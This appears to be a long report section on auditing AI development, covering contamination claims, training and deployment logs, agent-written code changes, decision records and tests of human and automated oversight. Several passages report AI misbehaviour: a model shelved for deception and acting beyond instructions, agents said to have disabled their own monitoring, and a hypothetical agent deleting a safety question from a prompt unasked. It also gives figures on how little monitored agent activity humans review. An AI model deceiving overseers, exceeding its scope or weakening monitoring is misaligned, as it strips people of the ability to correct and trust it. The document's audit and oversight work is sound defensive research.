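| Policy and version | Contamination policy, version 1: no fine-tuning example may contain a test question from B, release 1.0, word for word apart from formatting. Paraphrases and translations do not count. |
| Actions and period | Every fine-tuning run between the base model and the released weights, February to April 2026, including example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement learning prompts. The base model's own training is outside the claim. |
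| Records and writers | Hash of the released weights (release team); log of each run's starting weights, final weights and data files, with their hashes (computing platform, whose log the fine-tuning team cannot alter); the data files (storage service); the questions (publisher of B); report of the developer's own search for B (data team) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if a file that one of these runs read contains a question. Supported if the log accounts for every run, every listed file survives unaltered and the auditor's search finds no question. Otherwise undecidable. |
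| Out of reach | Why a question got into the data; how much it raised the score |

The definition of an "item" matters most. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, another open model from AI2, for reworded duplicates, which are examples from which a model could learn to solve a test question without seeing its text. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks. No published filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found. When they trained models on reworded questions from another benchmark, at the rate such duplicates occur naturally, accuracy on that benchmark's remaining questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. M's score on B could therefore be inflated even if the claim about M is true.

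The claim would be more useful if it also covered paraphrases, but it would be almost impossible to support, because no known search finds them all. A developer can instead claim that it ran a named search and removed what the search found. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes such a search for copies, paraphrases and translations of questions from 30 benchmarks. The developer removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data used after pre-training. Records of the search could show whether the developer carried it out, but not whether anything remained.

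Auditors also need to check the scope of a claim. *K2-Horizon* (2026) scanned its training data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Its removal figures omit the reasoning examples used for fine-tuning, because matches were still being removed from them when the figures were collected. An auditor would need a later record showing which version of those examples the training run used.

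The verdict on M depends on which records survive.

**All the records survive.** The platform's log lists three fine-tuning runs and eleven data files. The first run started from the base model, each later run started from the weights the previous run produced, and the hash of the last run's weights matches that of the released model. If the platform recorded the runs accurately, no unlisted run came between the base model and the released one. All eleven files match their hashes, and the auditor finds no question from B in them, so the records support the claim.

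**Half the data files are gone.** One of the remaining files contains a question from B word for word, and according to the log, the second run read that file. This contradicts the claim, whatever the missing files contain. Real developers train on test questions by mistake even when they filter their data. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

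Only the weights and the data team's signed search report remain, so the claim cannot be settled. The team reported finding nothing, but without the platform's log nobody can tell whether the training runs read the files that the team searched.

In this last case the auditor might run a membership test on B's questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, explain why a negative result would mean little. Let *e* be the difference between the test's average scores for seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of the scores for unseen ones. If the auditor tests *m* questions and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, the smallest share of seen questions that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

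2.49 / (*e* × √*m*)

With 500 questions and an *e* of 0.5, that share is about 22%, or 110 questions. But a single question is enough to make the claim false. The formula is only a rough guide, since Shihab and colleagues found it gave unreliable sample sizes when samples were small.

Reinforcement learning makes detection even harder. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), researchers trained a model on questions from a mathematics benchmark. After the model had made two passes through the questions, learning to imitate the answers, a simple test ranked a seen question above an unseen one 91% of the time. After comparable exposure through reinforcement learning, the difference between seen and unseen questions almost vanished. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning also weakens the traces of earlier fine-tuning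 on test questions. Even if M recited a question from B perfectly, M might have learned the question during the base model's training, which the claim does not cover.

The auditor should therefore report that the platform's log and the data files are missing, so that the developer knows what to keep for version 3.

### What no record settles

A record can have every required section and still be false. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, wrote three synthetic decision records and made 164 faulty copies of them. A format checker rejected every copy that lacked a required section and accepted all the others. He also constructed a false record that passed this check and three stricter ones. To find out whether a record is true, an auditor has to check it against the items it cites or against a record by another writer.

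Compliance with some policies depends on what a text means. If a policy forbids emails that disclose identifying information, an auditor can't tell whether it was followed from the fields for recipient, time and approval. Someone has to read the emails, and two readers may disagree.

A true record also doesn't show whether the decision was right. The safety lead may have approved a release exactly as the policy required, but the policy may have been too weak. Brandes points out that a good record of a wrong decision is still valuable because it lets a reviewer find the error.

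The auditor also cannot learn from a grant what the person who approved it understood. The server recorded that someone signed in to an account and approved a recipient and an attachment. That person may have read the document carefully or mistaken it for a different one. Tests can measure how often people catch a planted mistake when approving requests, but they cannot determine what one person was thinking on 4 March.

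## Recording data, code, training runs and changes

The auditor needed the training platform's log and eleven data files to settle the claim about model M. Nobody can recover these from the weights, so someone had to decide months before the audit to keep them. Developers therefore have to plan their records around questions that may come up later, such as what went into a model, what changed between two versions and who changed it.

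### What to keep from each stage

For each dataset, the developer should record the source, the method of collection, the licence, the filters it applied and the version that entered training. It should identify the version by a hash rather than a file name, because someone can save new contents under the old name. It should also keep the filtering code and its settings, because the same filter with a stricter threshold produces a different dataset.

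Version-control software such as Git gives each commit, or saved set of changes to the code, an identifier computed from its contents. The record of a training run should include that identifier, the settings and the random seed. Wong's (2026) experiments in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* show why the seed matters. Wong had AI agents propose small changes to machine-learning code and logged 1,445 trials on six tasks. In one series of 20 trials, the model's score rose from 0.7747 to 0.7827. But the starting version averaged 0.785 over five seeds, so the gain may have been luck.

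The settings in a file can differ from the settings in use. Some of Wong's runs used a fast mode that took the batch size and several other values from the computer's environment, so agents' repeated edits to the batch size in the script had no effect. Training software should therefore record the values that a run actually used. It should also record the processors and software library versions, because the same code and seed can produce slightly different weights on another machine.

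Hashes of the starting files revealed another mistake. Wong tested three times whether agents repeat fewer bad ideas when they can see notes on earlier trials. Only one of the three comparisons produced the full ranking that Wong had predicted. The hashes showed that each run in that comparison had started with the script left by the previous run instead of starting afresh. Without the hashes, this comparison would have looked like support for the prediction.

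Developers should log failed runs too. Wong switched off failure logging for 50 trials across two tasks, and the 43 that failed left no entry in the main log. That is not a typical rate of loss, since Wong chose the tasks to span different failure rates. On one task all 30 trials failed, so the log was empty, just as if nobody had run the experiment. Wong's normal system prevents this by writing a marker file before each trial and deleting it only once the outcome is in the log. After a crash, the leftover marker blocks further trials until someone logs the failure.

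Each saved checkpoint needs an entry with its training run, step number and hash. An evaluation record should include the checkpoint's hash, the versions of the test script and test set, and all the results. If a developer trains with three seeds and releases the best model, the other two models' results help a reader judge how much of the score was luck.

After release, a model's behaviour depends on its weights and on components chosen by the developer or the company using the model: the standing instructions (the prompt template), the settings that control how varied the answers are, the databases the model can search and the filters on its output. Each of these components needs a version number, and each change needs a log entry with the time and the name of the person who made it.

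### One format for all events

These records usually sit in separate, unlinked systems. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose that every system send its events to one log in a common format. Training software would send events such as FineTuneStart, CheckpointSaved and Evaluation. Release software would send DeploymentCompleted, RolloutChanged (when more or fewer users get the model) and ServingConfigChanged. While the model is in use, other software would log metadata about requests and responses, and staff would record when incidents are opened and closed. Human approvals, waivers and attestations would go into the same log.

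Every event has the same core fields:

- an event identifier, the time and the event type
- the system that sent the event and the actor responsible for it
- identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment (one installation of the model for a particular use)
- a free-form field for details
- two hashes, which link the entry to the previous one, and an optional signature

With the three shared identifiers, an investigator can trace a deployment to the model it used, then to the training run that produced the model, and then to the dataset that the run read.

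The code commit, base model and hardware have no core field of their own, so they go under "details", where a team can easily omit them or write them in different ways. To address this, Ojewale and colleagues let each sector add required fields and rules. A bank's rules could make the commit compulsory or require an approval event before any deployment.

### A complaint about mortgage advice

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the format with a hypothetical bank whose assistant answers customers' questions about mortgages. The bank fine-tunes another company's model on old customer-service transcripts and releases it to some of its web and mobile users. Months later, a loan officer passes on a complaint about a mortgage the assistant recommended. The customer had followed the assistant's advice, but the bank's underwriters then found the mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk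 profile.

The bank needs to know which model and prompt the customer got, who approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many companies this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. With a common log, part of the history might look like this invented example, which leaves out the event identifiers, the sending systems and the linking hashes:

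| Time (2026) | Event type | Actor | Identifiers | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Feb, 09:14 | DatasetRegistered | data team | chats-7 | 48,210 transcripts; file hash 7c1e; filter code at commit a41f |
| 9 Feb, 10:02 | FineTuneStart | training service | mortgage-4, chats-7 | base model release 2.1; commit c093; seed 17 |
| 9 Feb, 16:40 | CheckpointSaved | training service | mortgage-4 | step 1,800; weights hash 90bd |
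| 11 Feb, 11:25 | Evaluation | test service | mortgage-4 | weights 90bd; prompt 12; test set 6; 94% of answers acceptable |
| 13 Feb, 15:00 | Approval | risk committee | mortgage-4, web-2 | prompt 12; up to 5% of web customers |
| 16 Feb, 08:30 | DeploymentCompleted | release service | mortgage-4, web-2 | weights 90bd; prompt 12; 5% of web customers |
| 20 Apr, 14:12 | RolloutChanged | engineer 31 | web-2 | from 5% to 40% of web customers |
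| 4 May, 17:48 | ServingConfigChanged | engineer 31 | web-2 | from prompt 12 to prompt 13 |
| 11 May, 19:06 | InferenceResponseMetadata | chat service | mortgage-4, web-2 | conversation 8812; response hash e5f2 |
| 24 Aug, 10:20 | IncidentOpened | compliance team | web-2 | complaint about conversation 8812 |

The compliance team looks up conversation 8812, which took place on 11 May on deployment web-2. The team sorts that deployment's events by time and sees that prompt 13 had been live for a week and that the assistant was available to 40% of web customers. The weights have the same hash as the ones the bank tested. But the test and the approval both cover only prompt 12, and the approval allows at most 5% of customers. Either the bank exceeded what its committee had approved, or a later approval is missing from the log.

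The team can then compare the two prompts, but only if the bank kept the text of both. Suppose prompt 12 told the assistant to ask about income before recommending a mortgage, and prompt 13 left this out. The omission could explain the bad advice, but the order of events does not prove that it did, a limit that Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. To test the explanation, the bank could put the customer's questions to the model several times under each prompt and compare the answers. It would still have to ask engineer 31 why the prompt changed.

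Ojewale and colleagues also built a small open-source Python library that implements part of the design. Developers who use Hugging Face's standard training software can add a few lines of code to have the library log the settings, seed, scores and checkpoints. Other parts log datasets and requests to the finished model, and staff can enter approvals from the command line. This shows that the approach can work with common tools. They describe the extra effort as modest, but they publish no measurements of speed or storage and did not study developers or auditors using the library. No one has yet tested whether auditors could reconstruct a real incident faster with such a log, or whether having one changes how developers behave.

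### Where the records come from and what they miss

Most developers already have some of this evidence, in tools that engineers adopted for their own convenience.

| Source | What it captures well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Version control, such as Git | Which code changed, when and under whose account | Large data files and weights; settings typed in at launch; whether a person or an agent wrote the change |
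| Experiment trackers, such as MLflow | The settings, scores and output files of each run | Runs that nobody connected to the tracker; how one run's output became another's input; who approved the result |
| Data-versioning tools, such as DVC | The exact contents of each dataset version | Why someone removed data; copies made outside the tool |
| Hand-written documents, such as model cards | Purpose, reasons and known weaknesses | Changes since the author last updated them; anything the author forgot |

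DVC puts a small file containing the data's hash into Git and stores the data separately. If someone deletes the stored data, the hash remains, but an auditor can no longer search the data for a benchmark question. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) notes that experiment trackers record parameters, metrics and files, but that scientific work also needs a record of how inputs, processing steps and outputs relate. Users also often decide what a tracker stores. *yProv4ML* (2025) presents a tool designed to record a model's history in detail, but it too saves the content that the user chooses to track. If a run is missing from a tracker, that is therefore weak evidence that the run never took place.

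The best large-scale evidence on how complete records are comes from what developers publish. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models on Hugging Face had a model card, a document describing the model and its uses. The median card had about 238 words. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, using a tool that collects a model's public information into a machine-readable list of components. The lists included a licence for 73% of the models, a dataset for 39% and training settings for 25%. Nearly every model had a "description" entry, but only 211 of these contained more than placeholder text.

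Some of these gaps may be errors by the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, and it seems unlikely that every publisher left that out. The findings on licences and datasets are more informative, though publishers may keep internal records that they do not share. Nobody appears to have measured how complete those records are across companies. Erfan and colleagues show that a filled-in field can be useless, so an auditor who counts filled-in fields will overestimate what a developer has documented.

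### Changes made by AI agents

The bank's log records that engineer 31 changed the prompt, but an AI agent working from the engineer's account may have written the change. Agents now write most new code at some leading developers. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Anthropic's own model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Fortune (2026).

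Git does not reliably distinguish agents' commits from people's. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that an agent may add itself to a commit as co-author, appear as the author or leave no mark at all. In the mathematics project that *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes, language models made all 2,778 commits, but only 788 (28.4%) carried an agent's name. In the early months the agents ran on the researchers' own computers and used their Git accounts. The researchers could correct the record because they knew how they had worked, but an outsider reading the commit history would have credited people with most of the code.

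Software cannot reliably identify agents' commits afterwards. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 software projects, removed the agents' signatures and trained programs to recognise agents' work. Agents had signed about 6% of the commits in the test. At best, a third of the commits that a program flagged had originally carried an agent's signature. The share that agents actually wrote may be higher, because the study had to count unsigned agent commits as human. The programs relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change, which a developer can easily alter. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that coding tools should record who wrote a change when they commit it.

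Some open-source projects ask contributors to disclose their use of AI. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes one that requires them to label each contribution as fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. Reviewers can use these labels to decide what to check more closely, but investigators need more information. Guidance on auditability from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 recommends that developers of agents log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, results and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected.

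For a change to code or settings, the record should include at least:

- the exact version of the agent's model and of the software that runs it
- the instruction, and the person or agent that gave it
- each tool call and its result, including failed attempts
- the commit or setting that resulted, and the tests the agent ran on it
- the reviewer, whether human or AI, and the version they reviewed

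If the bank had kept all this for prompt 13, the record might show that engineer 31 asked an agent to "shorten the opening questions", that the agent deleted three of them, including the one about income, and that the tests checked only the prompt's format. It might also show that a second engineer then approved the change. The bank would learn that nobody had asked for the income question to be removed, and that the tests could not have caught the deletion. The agent's written reasoning might suggest a motive, but a model's explanation of an action can be wrong, so the bank would still need the record of tool calls. The log should also be independent of the agent. In Wong's system, separate software decides whether to keep a change and writes the log, so the agent that proposed the change controls neither the decision nor the log.

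A developer can also test whether its records of agents' work are complete. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of students' software projects, calculated the share of agents' commits that fell within two hours of a recorded working session. A commit with no session nearby suggests a missing record. An unrelated session within the two hours may hide a missing record, and the test overlooks commits that nobody marked as an agent's.

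### More changes than people can review

Agents also produce more work for reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared about 700 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After a company adopted agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. There was no statistically significant increase in the number of finished tasks. The increase in code may be much larger at AI developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025.

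One response is to let agents do the reviewing. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review and so had an interest in showing that review is a bottleneck, but Chen and Stratton found the same problem in data on actual work. Because the reviewer may now be an agent, a log entry that contains only the word "reviewed" no longer shows that a person looked at the change.

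Nobody can read millions of log entries either, but a consistent format lets software search them. The bank could have run a daily check for any deployment whose prompt had changed since its last evaluation. That check would have flagged web-2 within a day of 4 May, a week before the customer's conversation.

### Storage, privacy and how long to keep records

The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* lists large storage needs, slower development and the exposure of proprietary methods among the drawbacks of detailed records. Data and weights take up most of the storage. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with a billion weights takes up 2 gigabytes. Saving one after every update in a stage as long as OLMo 2 1B's mid-training would take about 48 terabytes, but saving one after every thousand updates would take about 48 gigabytes. A log entry with a hash takes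 up less than a kilobyte, so a developer can keep every entry. It should also keep the checkpoint it released, those it tested, and enough others to investigate a problem that arose during training.

Privacy is harder to manage, because the bank's training data consists of customers' conversations and a full log of requests would add more of them. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging metadata instead of text where possible, removing personal details and recording who looks at the log. They also warn against using the log to watch employees. Their library logs hashes of requests and responses, while the text can stay in a separate store with stricter access. However, a hash does not always hide the original text. Anyone who has the hash of a nine-digit account number can hash all billion possible numbers and find the match. Agents' logs also need protection, since tool calls may contain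 passwords or customer data.

Deleting conversation text early protects customers but can make a complaint impossible to resolve. If the bank erased conversations after 90 days, it would have deleted the text of conversation 8812 on 9 August, two weeks before the compliance team opened its investigation. The log would still show which prompt was live, but not what the assistant told the customer. The bank should base its retention period on how long complaints take to arrive, and suspend deletion for any conversation under investigation. It should also log its deletions so that an auditor can tell routine deletion from a lost file.

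### Signs that a trail is failing

A developer can quickly find missing identifiers by picking a live deployment and trying to trace it back to its training data. The trace fails if the deployment record contains only "latest model", or if two teams use different names for the same dataset. The developer can repeat this check every month on a few deployments, well before any audit.

An overwritten dataset is easy to miss because the file keeps the same name. Recomputing its hash and comparing it with the one recorded for the training run reveals the change. Ojewale and colleagues make the dataset's hash optional in their library, but a developer that leaves it out loses this check. The number of rows is a poor substitute because someone can correct a thousand labels without adding or removing a row.

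Manual fixes often go unlogged because people make them in a hurry. An engineer might edit a prompt directly on the server late on a Friday and intend to log the change on Monday. A program can find such fixes by working out from the log what the current settings should be and comparing them with the settings in use. Any difference means that someone made a change without logging it, or that a logged change never took effect.

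A tracker that shows few failed experiments should also raise suspicion, since much of the work in training a model fails. The computing platform's bills provide an independent check. If a team paid for 10,000 processor-hours in March and its logged runs account for 6,000, it should be able to explain the other 4,000.

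## Recording decisions and testing whether oversight works

The bank's log shows that its risk committee approved the mortgage assistant on 13 February. An auditor can tell that the approval came before the release, but not what the committee read or whether anyone objected. A fuller record could settle both points, but careful and careless committees can leave the same paperwork, so someone has to test the committee to find out whether it would have noticed a fault in the assistant.

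### What a decision record contains

A decision record should let someone who was not in the room reconstruct the decision. Ojewale and colleagues include the owner, the reasons, the model or deployment concerned, any constraints and the supporting documents. A fuller version would contain:

- the owner, by name, since nobody can later question "the safety team"
- the time of the decision, and the time someone wrote it down
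- the evidence the owner saw, in exact versions, including results that pointed the other way
- the rationale, meaning why that evidence met or failed the criteria
- any dissent, with names and reasons
- the conditions, such as a maximum share of customers
- the expiry, a date or event after which the decision no longer holds

Evidence needs particular care because the owner may never open a test report saved in a shared folder. If the owner approved a release on Wednesday and a bad result arrived on Thursday, the record should make that order clear.

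Dissent is the field in a decision record that people are most likely to leave blank. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. They also describe pressure on safety teams to sign off early so that a launch happens on time. If every record has "none" under dissent, the reviewers may have agreed or may have kept quiet. A company would learn more by asking each reviewer to write down a view before the meeting, when they don't yet know what the majority thinks. Some will still be less candid if they expect a court to read what they write.

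### Approvals, waivers and attestations

An approval gives permission under the normal rules, as when the bank's committee let the assistant serve up to 5% of web customers. A waiver gives permission to depart from a rule, within stated limits. Suppose the bank requires a new evaluation after every prompt change, and someone notices that the prompt contains last month's interest rates. The committee might let the team correct the rates immediately, provided it runs the evaluation within seven days. An attestation is a signed statement that something is true and gives no permission. For example, the data team might attest that it removed customers' names from the training transcripts.

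Teams sometimes get approval only after deployment, which an auditor can detect by comparing the times of the two. Teams also tend to keep relying on waivers after they expire. If a waiver lets an assistant run for seven days without an evaluation, and none has been done by then, the assistant is running without permission. A nightly search of the log can find such cases, but it will miss waivers that have been renewed. Someone should also count renewals, because a team that has renewed the same waiver six times has in effect dropped the rule without deciding to.

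The person signing an attestation may not know whether it is true. An auditor should ask the data team how it checked the transcripts for names, then search a sample for any that remain.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Earlier that day the Wall Street Journal had reported that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and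 one about reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

The public therefore learned the outcome and the general reason. A record that an auditor could check would add several details:

| Field | What the public learned | What a checkable record would add |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | No release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Hash of the tested weights; whether staff may still use the model |
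| Owner | The head of safety systems explained the decision | Who made it, and under what authority |
| Time | OpenAI confirmed it on 28 September | Dates of the tests and of the decision |
| Evidence | Worse than its predecessor on two evaluations | Scores, test versions, number of runs, results in the model's favour |
| Rationale | It "didn't quite meet the bar" | The bar itself, and when OpenAI set it |
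| Dissent | Researchers raised concerns | Who wanted to release the model, and the replies they got |
| Conditions and expiry | The October launch is off | What a new version would have to score, and who will review the decision |

The most important detail is when OpenAI set the bar. If it did so before the tests, an auditor can check whether the company followed its own rule. If staff decided afterwards that the results looked too bad, they may have been right, but the auditor has no criterion to check their decision against.

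It is also unclear which policy the model failed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* builds on this arrangement and relates it to new laws in California and the EU. But the *Preparedness Framework* ties its safeguards to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, whereas the faults Jain described concern the model's behaviour. An auditor would therefore have to find out whether the advisory group was involved.

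The cancellation is evidence that safety reviews at OpenAI can stop a launch. It is weaker evidence that the company applies the same standard every time. An auditor could check this by looking for a model that OpenAI released even though it scored as badly as GPT-6.1 Astra on the two evaluations.

### What an oversight mechanism should log about itself

AI developers often oversee their agents with a monitor, a program that checks their actions and raises an alert when something looks wrong. A person may then read the alert and stop the agent. Any of these steps can fail unnoticed unless the developer also logs them.

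| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Alerts raised, by type | A sudden surge, or a monitor that has gone quiet |
| Alerts a person read, and alerts that software closed | How much of the oversight is human |
| Times of the action, the alert, the first reading and the fix | Where the delay occurs |
| Overrides, with reasons | Reviewers who agree with every proposal or dismiss every alert |
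| Periods and systems without monitoring | Whether "no alerts" could mean that nothing was watching |

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected some of these figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts on the platform.

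Such a small share isn't necessarily a failure, because software filters and summarises the flags first, so the 50 may well be the most serious cases. That depends on the filter, and Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review.

Response times can mislead too. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A log of only the first response would show 18 minutes, although the agent could have kept working for almost three hours. Delays can also grow quickly in a crisis. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident with 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 a week, though they accept that reviewers could work faster in an emergency.

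In October 2026 OpenAI reported that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A monitor cannot record that it is off, so a separate system that the agents cannot change should record when the monitor is running and which agents it covers.

### How well people catch automated mistakes

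Many companies count on people to catch what software misses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. The best recent evidence on how well this works comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

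Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the work is sound. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Time was thus more informative than confidence, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used AI agents did no better than the rest.

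Vigilance seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that how well people review code just after seeing a fault is a poor guide to how well they will review it later.

Better interfaces may help reviewers less than reviewers think. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. A company that measured only speed and satisfaction would have judged the interface a success.

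AI reviewers can also miss errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked drafts based on companies' financial statements. Some drafts contained planted errors, and the model could look up the original figures one line at a time. It caught none of the errors without a lookup, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The record of a review should therefore include what the reviewer consulted, whether the reviewer is a person or a program.

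An agent's accuracy also doesn't show how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

None of these rates can replace measuring how well a developer's own reviewers perform. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on oversight for being either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. Reviewers at an AI company know their code better than laboratory participants do, but they may also have hundreds of changes waiting for review.

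### Planting faults to measure detection

Other industries test their reviewers by giving them problems with known answers. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents they do not know. Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in a similar way. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

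Suppose a reviewer checks 400 code changes written by AI agents, and a test team has secretly planted faults in 20 of them. The reviewer sends back three of the 20, approves those three after someone corrects them, and approves the other 17 unchanged. All 400 changes end up approved.

In the test, the reviewer caught 3 of 20 faults, a detection rate of 15%. Someone who saw only the record of 400 approvals could conclude that the oversight was working perfectly, since a person reviewed every change as the policy requires.

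Twenty faults is a small sample, so the reviewer's true rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range, calculated by a method that should include the true rate in about 95% of such tests. The Wilson interval suits small samples. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of planted faults and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

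With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 20, this comes to (0.246 ± 0.184) / 1.192, or about 5% to 36%. The simpler textbook formula gives a range that starts below zero, which is impossible for a detection rate.

If the developer requires reviewers to catch at least half of all faults, this reviewer clearly falls short. But the test is too small to track progress. Catching 5 of 20 next month would give a range of about 11% to 47%, which overlaps heavily with this month's range. Catching 30 of 200 would narrow the range to about 11% to 21%, but a developer would need to combine results from many months or many reviewers to reach 200 planted faults.

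The result also helps to estimate roughly how many real faults got through, which the log of approvals cannot do. Suppose the reviewer sent back six other changes because of real faults. If real faults are as hard to spot as planted ones, those six are about 15% of the total, so there were about 40 and the reviewer missed about 34. At the two ends of the interval, the total would be about 17 or 115.

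The planted faults have to resemble real ones, since obvious mistakes would overstate the reviewer's ability. The test team should record the hash of its list of faults before the test, so that nobody can later drop the ones the reviewer missed without being detected. It must also remove the 17 missed faults before the code reaches users, and log the removal. Even a well-designed test probably overstates everyday performance, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

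Pistillo and colleagues recommend planting faults across all of the agents' activity, including areas that the monitors do not cover. If a monitor flags 80% of planted faults and reviewers act on half of those, the two together stop 40%. Testing reviewers only on flagged work would give a success rate of 50% and miss the gaps in the monitoring.

Oversight of major decisions is harder to test. Pistillo and colleagues suggest giving people flawed proposals from AI agents and counting how many they override. They cite a trial in which each person's AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. But a company may make only a few major release decisions a year, too few for a useful rate, and executives may resent fake proposals. The company could instead show a panel the files from past decisions, with the outcomes removed, and see whether the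 panel spots the ones that turned out badly.

### Board committees and internal audit

A company's managers have an interest in launching its products, so someone else needs to check whether the managers follow the safety framework. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee has this role. The other five companies in the White House accord also aim to have board committees review compliance.

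Such a committee's findings depend on the papers it receives. OpenAI's leadership may reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so a committee that sees only the final decisions would miss disagreements between the two. It should see every rejected recommendation, waivers past their expiry, records of periods without monitoring, and the results of planted-fault tests. Its minutes should record what members read, what they asked and what changed as a result.

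Directors meet only occasionally and cannot trace records themselves, so that work suits the company's internal auditors. They might choose ten releases, check each for a complete decision record, and then test whether reviewers catch deliberately planted faults. The auditors should choose the releases themselves, because the department under review would be tempted to offer those with the tidiest files.

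Internal auditors should not operate the controls they test. The safety-monitoring teams promised under the accord, for instance, would be poor judges of their own monitors. Internal auditors also need to report directly to the board committee. If they report to the head of safety, the person whose work they criticise may decide their budget. An external auditor should still repeat some of the internal auditors' tests before relying on the results.

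A board committee can also list the decisions that AI agents may never make. Pistillo and colleagues suggest reserving for humans decisions such as starting a large training run, deploying a model inside the company or weakening the oversight of agents. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but as of November 2026 it had not said which. Once a company has a list, an auditor can search the log for any reserved decision that an agent made without a person. If an agent decided to weaken its own monitoring, that would be a clear breach, and the auditor could find it as long as the monitoring log survived.

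## Protecting records and proving which run produced a model

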